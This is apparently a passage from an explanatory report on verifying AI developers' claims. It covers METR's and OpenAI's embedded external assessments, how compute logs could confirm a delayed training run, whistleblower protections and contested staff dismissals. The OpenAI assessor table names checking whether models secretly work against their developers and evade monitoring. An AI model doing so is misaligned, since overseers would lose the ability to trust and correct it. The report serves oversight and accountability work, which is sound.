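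The public could check very little of this work. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's conclusions harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster. Readers no longer have to take Anthropic's word for how fast it is moving, but METR wrote that they had to rely on its own judgment "much more than would be ideal".

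METR also had incomplete information. It worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research and METR, which test AI systems for dangerous behaviour; Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme as a pilot. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication.

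| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Particular limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, including unreleased and partly trained ones, with training data, test results and monitoring records | It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
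| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and possibly its monitoring systems later | Saved versions of the model from that run, with transcripts and monitoring records | None announced beyond the general terms |
| Transluce, for six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and selected tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
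| Goodfire | What happens inside models as OpenAI trains them | The internal workings of models | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but plans to publish some findings |

None of the four is checking OpenAI's aims, and OpenAI does not deny that it wants to build AGI. If a company did deny it and offered assessors the same terms, the rule on internal models in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* would be a serious obstacle, because a hidden AGI system would almost certainly be used only internally. Transluce could still report its findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full version, but not to the public.

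Apollo's rule about employees would also make the claim harder to verify. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the rule. If an engineer told Apollo that the real purpose of a project was AGI, Apollo would need either the company's confirmation or independent evidence, which training records might not provide. If the company refused to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo could publicly report the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

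Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", where staff message one another. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

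These restrictions matter more for finding out what a company intends than for testing a model. A safety researcher can learn a lot about deception from transcripts and partly trained models, but casual messages between engineers may be better evidence of the company's intent.

Even so, the pilot lets outsiders see things they could not see by testing released products. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, so a test shortly before release comes too late to catch some of the worst dangers. Such a test would also come too late to catch a false statement about what the company already had.

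### Anthropic's delayed training run

People with the right access could confirm Anthropic's statement of 30 November 2026 that it had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he said that no incident had prompted it and that smaller-scale research would continue.

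Anthropic said only that it had put off one stage of the work, not that it didn't want to build the model, so checking the statement doesn't require a definition of AGI. But to confirm the whole claim, someone would have to establish that the training run had not started, that it would otherwise have started at least six weeks earlier, and that Anthropic postponed it for the reason Amodei gave.

Several records would help:

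- **Logs of the jobs on Anthropic's computers**, with the number of chips and the running time of each. Anthropic's engineers can see these, and METR's team could probably see them or ask for them.
- **Saved weights and pre-training results**, which would show whether a large new model was already learning. METR saw pre-training records during its earlier investigation.
- **Usage records held by cloud companies** such as Amazon and Google, which supply much of Anthropic's computing power.
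- **Training schedules written before the decision**, which would show the original start date. Managers and research staff would have these.
- **Messages and board papers about the decision**, which would show the reasons for it. Few people outside senior management are likely to have all of them.

To confirm that Anthropic chose to delay, an assessor would need to see dated plans and correspondence as well as technical records. Old schedules are easy to overlook, but the job logs would look exactly the same if Anthropic had always planned to start in January and had not delayed at all. A delay could also have happened without Anthropic choosing it, for example if new chips had arrived six weeks late.

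Anthropic could keep to the delay and still collect data, compare designs on small models, train existing models further with reinforcement learning, and use its best internal model to write code for the next one. All of this could make the January run faster or better.

Permitted research could use a great deal of computation. Suppose the delay freed 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In six weeks they could perform about 1.45 × 10^26 operations, more than enough to exceed California's threshold if they all went into training a single model. Anthropic could instead run 1,000 experiments of 1.45 × 10^23 operations each, about a fiftieth of the computation used to train Microsoft's MAI-Base-1. An assessor who looked only at the total would wrongly suspect that Anthropic had broken its commitment.

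The size of the largest single job would be a better guide, but the assessor would also have to check whether the jobs were connected. Twenty medium-sized jobs could amount to one large training run if each started from the weights the previous one had saved. The logs should show this if they are complete.

Amodei made two further commitments that are easier to check. Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse, and anyone can see whether it releases one. It will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities. An assessor could compare the date a model was ready with the date it was first used in that research. METR has already used a similar date in its work at Anthropic, the day most employees first got access to a model.

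Even if every record confirmed the delay, the delay might not slow progress much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Confirming from the logs that Anthropic kept its promise would therefore not establish that AI had become safer.

### What the law protects employees for reporting

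Employees can confirm things an assessor never hears about, but they risk their jobs by doing so. Whistleblower laws protect them mainly when they report danger or lawbreaking, and a company's false denial that it is building AGI may involve neither.

California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from punishing employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. An older, broader California law protects other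 employees who report suspected legal violations to the government or their superiors.

Suppose an engineer at Tolliver, the invented retailer, knows that managers privately call the product assistant "our AGI". SB 53 applies to the company because of the compute it used, but probably not to the engineer, who has no safety role. Even a safety researcher there would need reasonable cause to believe the project was dangerous or that Tolliver had misled people about catastrophic risk. Knowing only that the company had denied its ambition to build AGI would not be enough.

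Federal protection depends mostly on whether investors were misled. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud internally or to the government. If Tolliver were listed and its managers had told shareholders that it had no general-purpose AI project, the engineer would have a much better case. The SEC can also pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. Training logs are usually trade secrets, but another law lets employees disclose such secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

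Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting employees who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company broke no law. The bill does not appear to have passed.

Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has protected people who report violations of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. Someone who goes to the press has protection mainly if official reports brought no action or the danger is imminent. The law covers only reports of violations, and a company's false public denial that it is building AGI probably would not be a violation.

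None of these laws clearly protects an employee who speaks to an outside assessor such as METR or Apollo, which are neither regulators nor the employee's superiors. An employee who tells them something without the company's permission may therefore have less protection than one who tells the attorney general the same thing.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the company, an investigation found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

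Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. OpenAI may have accepted that Korbak should talk to METR but objected to what Korbak shared or how. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policies to judge whether the objection was reasonable, because a company can use a secrecy rule for good reasons, to protect technical secrets, or to get rid of inconvenient employees.

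Whichever account is right, the dismissals probably made OpenAI's other employees more careful. Five weeks later the company announced that assessors would work on its premises, with a list of approved employees for Apollo to talk to. An engineer who was not on the list and remembered what happened to Korbak would have to be quite brave to approach the assessors.

### Can assessors be independent of the company that lets them in?

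Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

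Money is a smaller problem, but still a problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. OpenAI is not paying Transluce, but it will cover Transluce's computing costs and has to approve the Transluce staff who take part. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire is said to have turned down the offer.

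The main reply to the concern that assessors will withhold criticism to keep their access is that they may publish their findings, and METR has published criticism of Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged the evidence inadequate to support its conclusion. Among other mistakes, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, before the company announced that it had.

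But METR has not yet faced a hard case. In both reviews it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, so Anthropic could accept the criticism. It would be harder to publish a finding that a chief executive had lied about what the company was building, especially if the evidence came from files the company could redact. Assessors who depend on a company for access may also avoid asking for things they expect it to refuse, without readers knowing.

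As a partial remedy, Transluce plans to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If a company denied having an AGI project and then refused to show assessors its largest training runs, the refusal would be informative even if the assessors could report nothing else. This works only if assessors request everything they would need, including what they expect to be refused.

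Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors omits their legal authority. Banks cannot refuse to be examined, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their assessors and agreed the terms with them. The two companies had also made public pledges that would have been embarrassing to drop. Larkspur, the hypothetical translation company, has made no such pledge, and few people would notice if it never let an assessor in.
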